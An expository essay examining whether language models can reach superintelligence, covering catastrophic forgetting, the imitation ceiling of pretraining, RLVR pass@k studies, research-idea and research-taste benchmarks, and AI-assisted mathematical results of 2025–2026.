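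The main technical difficulty with updating a model more often is that new learning tends to damage old knowledge. Zhang cites experiments by Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues in which adding new facts quickly corrupted memories already stored in the network. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study material from a passage and then update its weights on that material. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without the text in view, rose from 33% to 47%. But its accuracy on earlier passages fell as it studied more of them. In 2026 Kimuya and colleagues still listed continual learning and memory consolidation among the capabilities that current transformer-based models lack by design.

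How much this matters depends on how often the weights would have to change. A superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, might spend a year on a single project. A model with frozen weights would have to keep a year of discoveries in its notes. Developers could instead retrain it every few weeks on its findings, but they would need to tell which findings were right and prevent the new training from erasing what the model had learned before.

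## Whether training on human text sets a ceiling

Training data might keep language models from reaching superintelligence even if their architecture permits it. The models learn mostly from what people have written, and there is no text by a superintelligence for them to learn from. A model that predicted human writing perfectly would seem to write only as well as humans do.

### The imitation argument

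Pretraining rewards a model for matching human text, mistakes included. Suppose a puzzle appears all over the web, and 70% of the people who answer it get it wrong in the same way. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% gets an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 90% gets 1.64, because it leaves only 10% for the common wrong answer. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so pretraining penalizes a model for being right more often than the people it learns from.

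The online essay *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* applies this idea to superintelligence ("FOOM" is slang for a runaway rise in AI ability). It describes a network large enough to simulate a person with an IQ of 1,000, while doubting that such a number means much. The essay argues that the network would never simulate such a person, because nobody with an IQ above 200 wrote any of its training text. It would instead imitate ordinary people very accurately.

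The author guesses that developers could extrapolate from the cleverest human writers to an IQ of about 240. To get further, they would need these simulated geniuses to write a new training set larger than the internet. If a model k times as smart needs k times as much text, and each page takes k times as much computing to write, the total computing grows as k². Going from an IQ of 100 to 240 would take 2.4², or about 5.8, times as much computing as simulating the writing of today's internet, and the next step would take even more. The author admits that the scaling assumptions are guesswork.

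However, predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" may have started with the two primes and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. A scientist writes down a measurement after doing the experiment, while a model that predicts the number has to work out how the experiment will go. The essay's author accepts a related exception: Wikipedia articles and scientific papers take many people and many drafts to write, and a model could learn to write such text in a single pass.

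Predicting text can take more skill than writing it, so human skill is not a strict upper limit on what prediction can teach. But models do not necessarily learn the extra skill. If a text gives the product of two 300-digit primes and then lists the primes, a model will fail to predict them, and training will not teach it how. Breadth is a more dependable advantage. One model can absorb the literature of thousands of specialities, so it could connect findings by people who never read each other's work.

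### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, objects to how language models learn. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that language models lack a model of the world and mimic people who have one. He said they "have the ability to predict what a person would say," but not what will happen. An agent that learns from experience does something, sees the consequence and adjusts. It has a goal, so its actions can be right or wrong. Sutton thinks text prediction provides no such standard, only a record of what somebody wrote.

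Patel replied that imitation gives a model a good starting point. The model then solves some difficult problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes, as it did for a model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

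Sutton granted that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle. But he argued that, historically, AI researchers who built in human knowledge tended to have trouble moving beyond it, and were then outperformed by methods that learned from experience and computation. That may happen again, but this is a prediction about which method will reach superintelligence first, and a slower method can still get there.

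Much of the objection also applies more to pretraining than to RLVR, in which a model does have a goal, tries things and changes according to the results. Part of the objection still holds, because this experience comes from a limited set of tasks and ends when training does. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows.

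### Three ceilings

In the 2025 exchange *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Abram Demski said it would be an odd coincidence if AI progress stopped right around human level. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replied that the training data comes from humans, which would explain such a stop very well. Demski agreed, but said that each kind of training has its own ceiling.

Pretraining can at best bring a model to the level of what humans can write in large quantities. Preference training, in which people compare a model's answers, raises the ceiling to what humans can recognise as good. This is higher because more people can tell a gripping novel from a dull one than can write a gripping one. In practice the gain is smaller, because the raters often work quickly and the second network that developers train to imitate their judgements learns them only in part.

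Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises the ceiling again, to what a program can check. A proof checker can confirm a proof that no mathematician could have found. For tasks like this, human ability no longer sets the ceiling, though the model still has to find an answer that passes the check.

### Deductive and inductive closure

Demski also considers how much a model could infer from what people already know. The "deductive closure" of human knowledge is everything that follows from known facts. Suppose one paper shows that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another shows that a parasite dies when that enzyme stops working. The closure includes the conclusion that enough of the drug will kill the parasite, even if nobody has read both papers.

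If the ceiling is everything that follows from what humans already know, it is extremely high in mathematics, because it includes every theorem that follows from the accepted axioms. It included the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof in November 2026. But this ceiling is a weak guide to the future, because it describes what a reasoner could reach with unlimited effort, and the effort required is usually the obstacle.

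The "inductive closure" adds general rules inferred from known cases. If f(2) = 7, f(5) = 16 and f(10) = 31, a reasonable guess is that f(x) = 3x + 1, even if that rule appears in no document. Demski cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in which models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the code for it. A system could then draw conclusions from the new rule, look for patterns in those conclusions, and so on.

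Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed by the experiment because he thinks the models attached a new name to an idea they already had, whereas a child largely works out what a chair is before learning the word. He also argues that the training data lacks the most important part of discovery. Mathematicians publish the proof and leave out the false starts, the half-formed combinations and the small judgements that made them drop one approach and try another.

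Demski agreed that a human who knew everything a language model knows could do much more with it. In his experience, a model could explain category theory like a good textbook, then make basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly new way. He had not tried this with reasoning models, and the mathematical results of 2026 have made the example out of date. Those results are also relevant to the concern that human text lacks a record of how discoveries were made. In RLVR, a model produces its own false starts, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to a correct answer, even if no human ever wrote such reasoning down.

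### Does RLVR add ability or bring it out?

If RLVR only makes a model more consistent at what pretraining already taught it, human text still sets the limit. The way RLVR works gives good reason to suspect this. In a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With two right answers out of eight, each right answer ends up with +1.73 and each wrong one with −0.58, and the program makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

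If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore cannot learn from problems that are too hard for it.

Researchers use a measure called pass@k to test what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it usually does. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this is about 63%. If training then raises p to 0.5, pass@1 rises from 1% to 50%, but pass@1,000 hardly changes because it was already above 99.9%. A gain at large k is therefore better evidence of a new ability than a gain at k = 1.

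Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after RLVR. They tested several families of open models with up to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and problems with images, allowing as many as 1,024 attempts. The trained models won at small k. At large k the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

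| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made the model almost three times as likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes existing reasoning more likely but adds no fundamentally new kind of reasoning.

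They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger model, did raise scores at large k. The smaller models could therefore have learned more than they did from RLVR.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this account with a small test. It isolated 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

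### Lucky guesses and lost problems

A base model might reach a right answer through bad reasoning, especially given hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if the answer is right and another language model judges the reasoning correct. On this measure, a model with 32 billion weights trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

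The criticism of answer-only scores is fair, but it probably does not explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school problems it solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

The average can also hide gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026) tracked individual problems that a base model had failed 256 times. During ordinary RLVR, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total number it could solve fell.

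One possible explanation is that much of the training goes to problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in every eight attempts on average, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Unlike standard GRPO, their method gives failures a negative score even when every attempt fails, which pushes the model away from what it has tried.

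An improved training method raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 2025 competition. That is three more problems out of 30, and the gain on the other three tests was at most 0.4 percentage points. Failing 256 times also does not prove that a problem was out of reach, because a model that solves it once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

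### Longer training and easier steps

A training run of 450 steps is short. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer for more than 12,500 steps in an artificial setting where they knew everything the model had seen. The model first learned simple rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". It then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

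The two hardest levels were harder than anything in the RLVR training set. The base model solved none of the 32 problems at those levels in 1,024 attempts, but after RLVR the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed them. Abdulsalam and colleagues obtained a similar result when an existing language model with 4 billion weights learned to simplify logical circuits. It applied its shortcuts to new variables and to one pattern it had never needed in training.

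This is good evidence that RLVR can build a skill the base model almost never shows. But the new skill was a compressed combination of rules the model already knew, and the problems were hard because of the length limit. Most of the training problems were also relatively easy, and solving them gave the model something to build on.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows what happens without such steps. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48215 becomes 82154. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 48215 becomes 78215. All three models mastered both operations, but in 64 attempts none solved a test problem that combined them. RLVR then did not improve two of the models. The third model's first-attempt success rate rose from zero to 48%, and before RLVR it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least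 once.

After seeing 100 worked combinations, one of the models that had previously learned nothing scored 6%, and RLVR then raised its score to 45%. Cai and colleagues tried something similar with real mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they gave models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of what the models could do, then applied RLVR. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This approach is harder to use with the most advanced models, because they have no stronger model to learn from.

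Other work is less encouraging. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught models to reason forwards from the facts, backwards from the goal, or both. RLVR helped them choose between the methods they knew and apply them to longer problems, but models taught only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that long training on difficult problems can make a model forget how to solve easier ones.

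Together, the experiments suggest that RLVR can extend a model's abilities when the model occasionally succeeds, or when easier problems lead up to harder ones. When the model never succeeds, RLVR gives it little to learn from. But whether it ever succeeds depends partly on how many attempts it gets. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.08% chance of appearing in a group of eight, and a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000. A company that can afford more attempts can therefore train on rarer successes, and each success makes the next one more likely.

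A base model's limits also need not match those of humans. The published experiments use models far smaller than the leading ones, and in 2026 the largest systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If the base models behind those systems could already produce those proofs, then a base model trained mostly on human text can go well beyond what any human has written.

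### Why AlphaZero had it easier

AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, learned without any human games, so the argument that imitation sets a ceiling does not apply to it. AlphaZero shows that a system can go far beyond human ability by learning from the results of its own actions.

Board games suit this kind of learning unusually well. Their rules are enough to simulate play perfectly and determine who won, so a program can play and score millions of games using only computing power. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. One side usually wins when a beginner plays a copy of itself, so even a very weak player gets a useful signal, whereas a language model that fails a hard proof eight times gets none.

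Go also has far fewer moves to explore. A player has at most 361 points to place a stone, while a language model typically chooses each token from 100,000 or more and may write thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on its answer. Yue and colleagues argue that a language model could hardly find a correct answer from a random start, so it needs pretraining. They add that pretraining also holds the model back, because most attempts that depart from familiar patterns are nonsense and training discourages them. This gives some support to Sutton's worry about getting locked into human knowledge, although for language, starting from nothing looks much worse.

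### Transfer beyond checkable tasks

Even very strong RLVR leads to superintelligence only if it also improves models at tasks that no program can grade. Demski expects some transfer, because asking models to reason step by step already improved their answers on many kinds of task, and RLVR teaches them which steps tend to work. This is plausible, since breaking a problem into parts and rechecking doubtful steps should help in law or history as well as in algebra.

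The evidence is thin, however. The circuit experiment showed transfer only from one checkable problem to another very similar one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at broader trends and found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. On those three, models trained to reason improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But the three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where companies had focused their efforts and programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

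The fourth measure tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration. A program can grade these tasks too, so the gains may not have carried over fully even to a similar kind of programming. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

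A later postscript to *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* says that models might train themselves far beyond human level where feedback is fast and reliable, as in mathematics, and that superhuman AI mathematicians might arrive long before comparable scientists. It expresses doubt that such training could cover everything a superintelligence would need. If skills learned in one field transfer poorly to others, developers will have to find a separate source of feedback for each field, and in some fields a single result takes years to check.

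## Posing questions

A proof checker can confirm a proof in seconds, but people may have to work on a research question for years before they know whether it was worth asking. If language models improve fastest where feedback is quick, they should be weakest at choosing questions, so sceptics have good reason to emphasise this objection.

### Four abilities under one name

At its easiest, posing a question means producing a well-formed one, which evidence or a proof could settle. Finding one that nobody has asked before is only a little harder. "Is the number of primes below a billion whose digits add up to 37 odd or even?" is precise and probably new, but it isn't worth a mathematician's time. Judging whether a question is worth the effort is therefore a separate ability. Setting a research direction is another, and it means choosing questions that build on one another for months and dropping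 those that lead nowhere.

Computer programs could produce new, well-formed questions long before language models existed. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) traces automated discovery back to programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as BACON, which searched for simple numerical laws relating two variables. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that conjectured inequalities between properties of graphs (networks of points and lines). Graffiti discarded any conjecture that failed on a stored example, and kept each of the others only if it gave a tighter bound than every earlier conjecture on at least one example. Mathematicians later proved some of these conjectures and refuted others. More recently, a team in Israel built the Ramanujan Machine, which proposes formulas for constants such as π by finding ones that match the constant's value to many digits.

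These programs judged what was interesting by a rule a person had written, so they could pose only the kind of question their designers already had in mind. Language models need no such rule and can write a well-formed question on almost any subject. Researchers therefore test whether the questions are new and good, usually by asking experts to judge them without knowing who wrote them.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

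Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford ran the best-known comparison of LLM and human research ideas in 2024, in natural-language processing. Their LLM system searched the literature, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the system's ideas as more novel than those of human experts.

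The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether the ideas worked. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea by an expert or by the LLM system. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The scores of the LLM ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes, on a ten-point scale:

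| Measure | Change for LLM ideas | Change for expert ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the LLM ideas to be more effective than the human ones, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83. Afterwards the LLM ideas scored lower, 4.13 against 4.78, although that difference was not statistically significant. To explain the change, Si and colleagues pointed to the ideas themselves and to the difficulty of judging an idea before anyone has tried it. They ruled out changes made to the ideas by the researchers who ran the experiments.

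The way the system selected its ideas may explain part of the drop. Suppose an idea's apparent quality and actual quality correlate at 0.3. The best-looking of 1,000 independent ideas will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in apparent quality, but on average only about one standard deviation above in actual quality. An expert who writes a single idea hasn't selected it from many for how good it looks, so the drop should be smaller when someone tries it. On this account, the models' weak point was judging ideas. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) summarises research from this period in a similar way, reporting that LLM proposals looked novel but were less varied and less feasible, and that models could not reliably evaluate their own ideas.

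All the LLM ideas in the follow-up came from the 2024 study, so they reveal little about the ability of current models. A newer comparison, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), extracted the central ideas of published papers, gave models the earlier work that each paper had built on, and asked them for their own ideas. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range and tended to combine a prominent technical concept with a related one. The human ideas were more often small and specific, such as replacing a part that kept failing or separating two mechanisms that earlier work had confused.

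That comparison favours the humans because their ideas came from finished papers. They had probably spent months on the problem, and most ideas that failed along the way would have gone unpublished. The models had only read the background. The difference in style is still informative, but it doesn't show how a model would do after working on the same problem for as long.

### Judging what is worth doing

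In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement by itself. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write research proposals on AI safety, then asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident about which was better. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

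With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so Fable 5's score is hard to distinguish from guessing. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers rather than whether a proposal would succeed, which experts can misjudge badly, as Si's follow-up showed. But people who decide what to fund or pursue also have to judge proposals before seeing the results, and they seem to agree with each other much more than the model agrees with them.

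METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave models the harder task of designing new AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and its staff scored the designs. This is close to posing a research question, because the designer has to decide what is worth finding out and what observation would reveal it. METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that none was good enough for METR to use. The difference matters because an evaluation might give researchers a useful idea without being good enough to adopt.

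Both articles also report progress. A year ago METR rated models "clearly below the bar" on this task, whereas it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This rating is compatible with the failure to produce a usable evaluation, because a design could meet a general standard of competence and still not be one that METR would choose to run. More broadly, METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks as well as at those with checkable answers. However, METR has few hard-to-score tasks, as Faisal notes, so nobody can yet calculate a reliable rate of progress on them.

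### Choosing the next experiment

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides "research taste" into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tests the last two. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The model decides which experiment to run, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. It can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Every model uses the same coding agent, so being a better programmer gives a model no advantage.

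Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it could reach the same score with less than half the computing for experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of its lead is uncertain. A run cost about a thirtieth of what an expert's run cost. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have not accelerated in the same way.

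Deciding what to try next is a form of posing questions. For example, if a model fails, a researcher may have to find an experiment that shows whether it has too little data or its learning rate is too high. Opus 5.5 appears to do this better than strong human researchers, at least on these eight problems. But a person had already decided that each problem was worth solving and how to score a solution.

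No comparable benchmark exists for setting a research direction over months, so the best evidence is what AI companies do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This might partly reflect caution, since a company has good reasons to keep people in charge even if a model could choose well.

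Assessments of the models' abilities support this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model "remains far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. METR (2026) later found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the newer model could fully automate AI research and development. Neither assessment measures the choice of research direction separately from researchers' other work.

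### Who posed the problems that AI solved

The sceptic's strongest observation is that people had already posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946. The Jacobian conjecture, which a human mathematician and Claude Fable showed to be false in three or more dimensions, is on a list of problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale published in 1998. *How much has discovery accelerated?* tracks mathematical progress by counting solutions to problems on several such lists, all compiled by people.

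Humans did pose the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A problem usually becomes famous by resisting experts for decades, and a question that a model posed in 2025 has not had that time. The famous problems solved in 2026 would therefore have had human authors even if current models were brilliant at posing questions. A better test is whether specialists start working on questions that language models posed first. The celebrated results of 2026 include no example of this, and a sceptic can fairly ask for one.

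A model given a famous problem also does not have to judge whether the problem is important. As *How much has discovery accelerated?* points out, a generic prompt can conceal the expertise that went into choosing the problem. Before the proof of November 2026, Anthropic described a result on the Riemann hypothesis in which a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. A person can know that the Riemann hypothesis matters without being a mathematician, because mathematicians have been saying so for more than a century.

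But solving a large problem involves posing many smaller ones. A mathematician might ask whether a simpler statement is true, whether it would be enough to prove the theorem, and what definition would make it easier to handle. In the Riemann example, Anthropic left all of these mathematical choices to Claude. Other projects left less to the model, or a different kind of choice:

| Work | What people supplied | What the model chose |
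|---|---|---|
| Claude's earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis | The hypothesis | The mathematics from there on |
| AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system | The problems and programs to score the answers | Candidate solutions |
| Anthropic's search for security flaws | The software and an instruction to find a flaw | Where to look and what to suspect |
| TasteVal | The problem, the score and a coding agent | The experiments and the conclusions |
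| METR's evaluation-design test | The purpose of the evaluation | What to measure and how |

The claim that models only answer questions people give them is therefore false for the smaller questions within a headline problem. But the METR test, which gave models the most freedom to choose the question, had the least impressive results. It was also the only test with no quick way to check whether a choice was good, so the table can't show which of these differences made it harder.

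Security research suggests that a model may find something new more easily than something important. From January to late June 2026, developers disclosed 36 vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. *How much has discovery accelerated?* counts 15 of them as linked to AI. Twelve of those 15 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. These numbers are small, and most of the 15 count as AI-linked only because the person credited works for an AI security company.

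Yu and colleagues help explain what is still missing by distinguishing exploration, which tests uncertain options that a search can already reach, from discovery, which widens what the search can reach. A program that tries new variants of a known antibody is exploring, while one that comes up with a new family of designs is making a discovery. But this definition applies only when someone can state what the search is for. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude kinds of science in which nobody can do that yet, although much of the difficulty of posing an original question lies there.

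### Missing rewards or missing drives

One explanation for the gap is that nothing in training rewards a good question. The execution study took more than 4,300 hours of expert work to assess 43 ideas. Reinforcement learning needs far more examples, and it may take years after a project ends to learn whether its question was a good one. If this explanation is right, models should choose questions well when results arrive within hours and badly when they take years. Their judgement should also improve wherever developers can speed up the feedback.

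The other explanation is that people ask good questions because they are curious, want something, or have run into a problem in their own work, and that models lack these drives and experiences. If so, models should be poor at choosing questions of every kind, including small ones with quick answers, and more of the current training should make little difference.

The evidence fits the first explanation better. On TasteVal, which gives quick feedback, a model chose experiments better than the experts did. Progress on METR's evaluation-design task also counts against the idea that drives are essential, because nobody thinks models acquired human curiosity in the past year. Jedlička calls AI research assistants "fundamentally reactive" because they respond to requests rather than pursue their own goals. But developers can put a model in a loop with a standing instruction to find and investigate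 unexplained results. The model could then start investigating without any desire to know the answer, though it would still need good judgement about which results deserve attention.

Yu and colleagues' experiments also support the feedback explanation. The experiments paired a language model with a statistical model that learned from each result and predicted how well new candidates would do and how uncertain each prediction was. In simulated antibody design, after 200 evaluations, this system found candidates with 18.2% lower binding energy (lower is better) than a language model that only reflected on its own results. Better use of feedback was enough to improve the choice of candidates. But this worked because every candidate received a score, and new research questions don't receive one.

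Developers could try to get around the delay by showing a model the state of a field in 2010, asking it to choose between research questions, and rewarding it for picking those that later proved fruitful. But a model that has read later papers may simply remember which questions succeeded. Nobody knows what would have come of the questions that scientists ignored, either, so the model might learn to predict which questions are fashionable. Human researchers face the same delays and gaps, however, and many still develop good judgement after a handful of projects and a lot of criticism from colleagues. Slow feedback therefore makes this ability harder to train, but not necessarily impossible.

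The role of experience is harder to dismiss than that of drives. People often learn that part of a method is unreliable by watching it fail, and the human ideas in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* often involved repairing such parts. If models lack experience, a system that has run a hundred experiments with a method should ask better questions about it than the same model after only reading about it. Researchers could test this in weeks. A positive result would also suggest a remedy, since an LLM system can run experiments and keep notes on what went wrong.

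### Whether people could supply the questions

Whether superintelligence requires this ability depends on the definition. Bostrom's covers virtually all domains of interest, and deciding what to investigate is surely one of them. A system would fall short of his definition if it could solve any problem people gave it but had mediocre judgement about which problems mattered. The Google DeepMind definition compares a system with experts on a single problem, and a person could supply that problem.

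Even then, the system would have to pose nearly all the smaller questions itself. Suppose it ran 10,000 copies of a model and each settled one question an hour. They would settle 240,000 questions a day. A person who spent ten minutes thinking up each question could supply 48 in an eight-hour day, so keeping the system busy would take 5,000 people. People can realistically choose the main goals and leave the rest to the system, which is roughly what OpenAI describes.

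Models could also propose the main questions and leave people to choose between them. This would combine the models' ability to generate many ideas with the judgement of researchers, which still seems to be better. It would be slow if people had to investigate each proposal properly, and they could overlook a question whose importance no human could yet recognise. But it could produce an enormous amount of science, and a system that worked this way might be superhuman at solving problems long before it could choose them as well.

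## Developing solutions

LLM systems have settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science since April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that language models had memorised nearly every known fact, yet "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". A person who knew that much would surely keep noticing connections that specialists had missed, so sceptics took the lack of discoveries as a sign that models can only repeat or rearrange what people have already worked out. The new results refute that claim in its original form, but they do not cover every kind of problem.

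### The dispute in 2025

Cole Wyeth, a blogger who had tried to use language models in mathematical research, wrote that they "have never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and produced no new insight in any science. Demski thought this might be wrong, asked readers for counterexamples, and offered one he had heard second-hand. A chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis asked a model for help, and the model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that worked. The chemist then searched for the idea in print, knowing exactly what to look for, and did not find it.

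Readers proposed better-documented cases, but each had a weakness. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write millions of short programs, a few of which produced a record-sized solution to a puzzle about points in eight dimensions. A critic replied that the model was only one part of a larger search. Google's Co-Scientist suggested five hypotheses to a team of biologists, one of which matched a result they had not yet published. But the team had given the system a related paper of their own, and at least one of five guesses is quite likely to resemble the answer.

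In a third case, a model suggested a conjecture to the mathematicians Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, who proved it themselves. The model then wrote a more elegant proof, but they had to pick it out of many bad ones.

These objections were reasonable, but they left it unclear what would count as a discovery. Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture in mathematics would count, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. This is a good test because other people can check a proof, and if experts have looked for one for decades without success, the model is very unlikely to have copied it from its training data.

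Another participant warned against treating insight as all or nothing. Mathematicians often think up several half-formed ideas, reject most of them, and find something useful while failing to make the last one work. Models could already do part of this work. The participant argued that if people gave humans all the credit until a model could do all of it alone, progress would look like a sudden jump.

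### From small improvements to famous problems

Models were already making modest contributions in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results.

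The results of 2026 were much larger:

| Month | Problem | Outcome | How others checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | False | Nine outside mathematicians |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | False in three or more dimensions | Hand calculation and proof checkers |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | Solutions can break down | Lean |
| October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False | Lean |
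| November | Riemann hypothesis | True | Lean and several independent checkers |
| November | VP ≠ VNP | True | Lean |
| December | Invariant subspace problem | The answer is no | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step.

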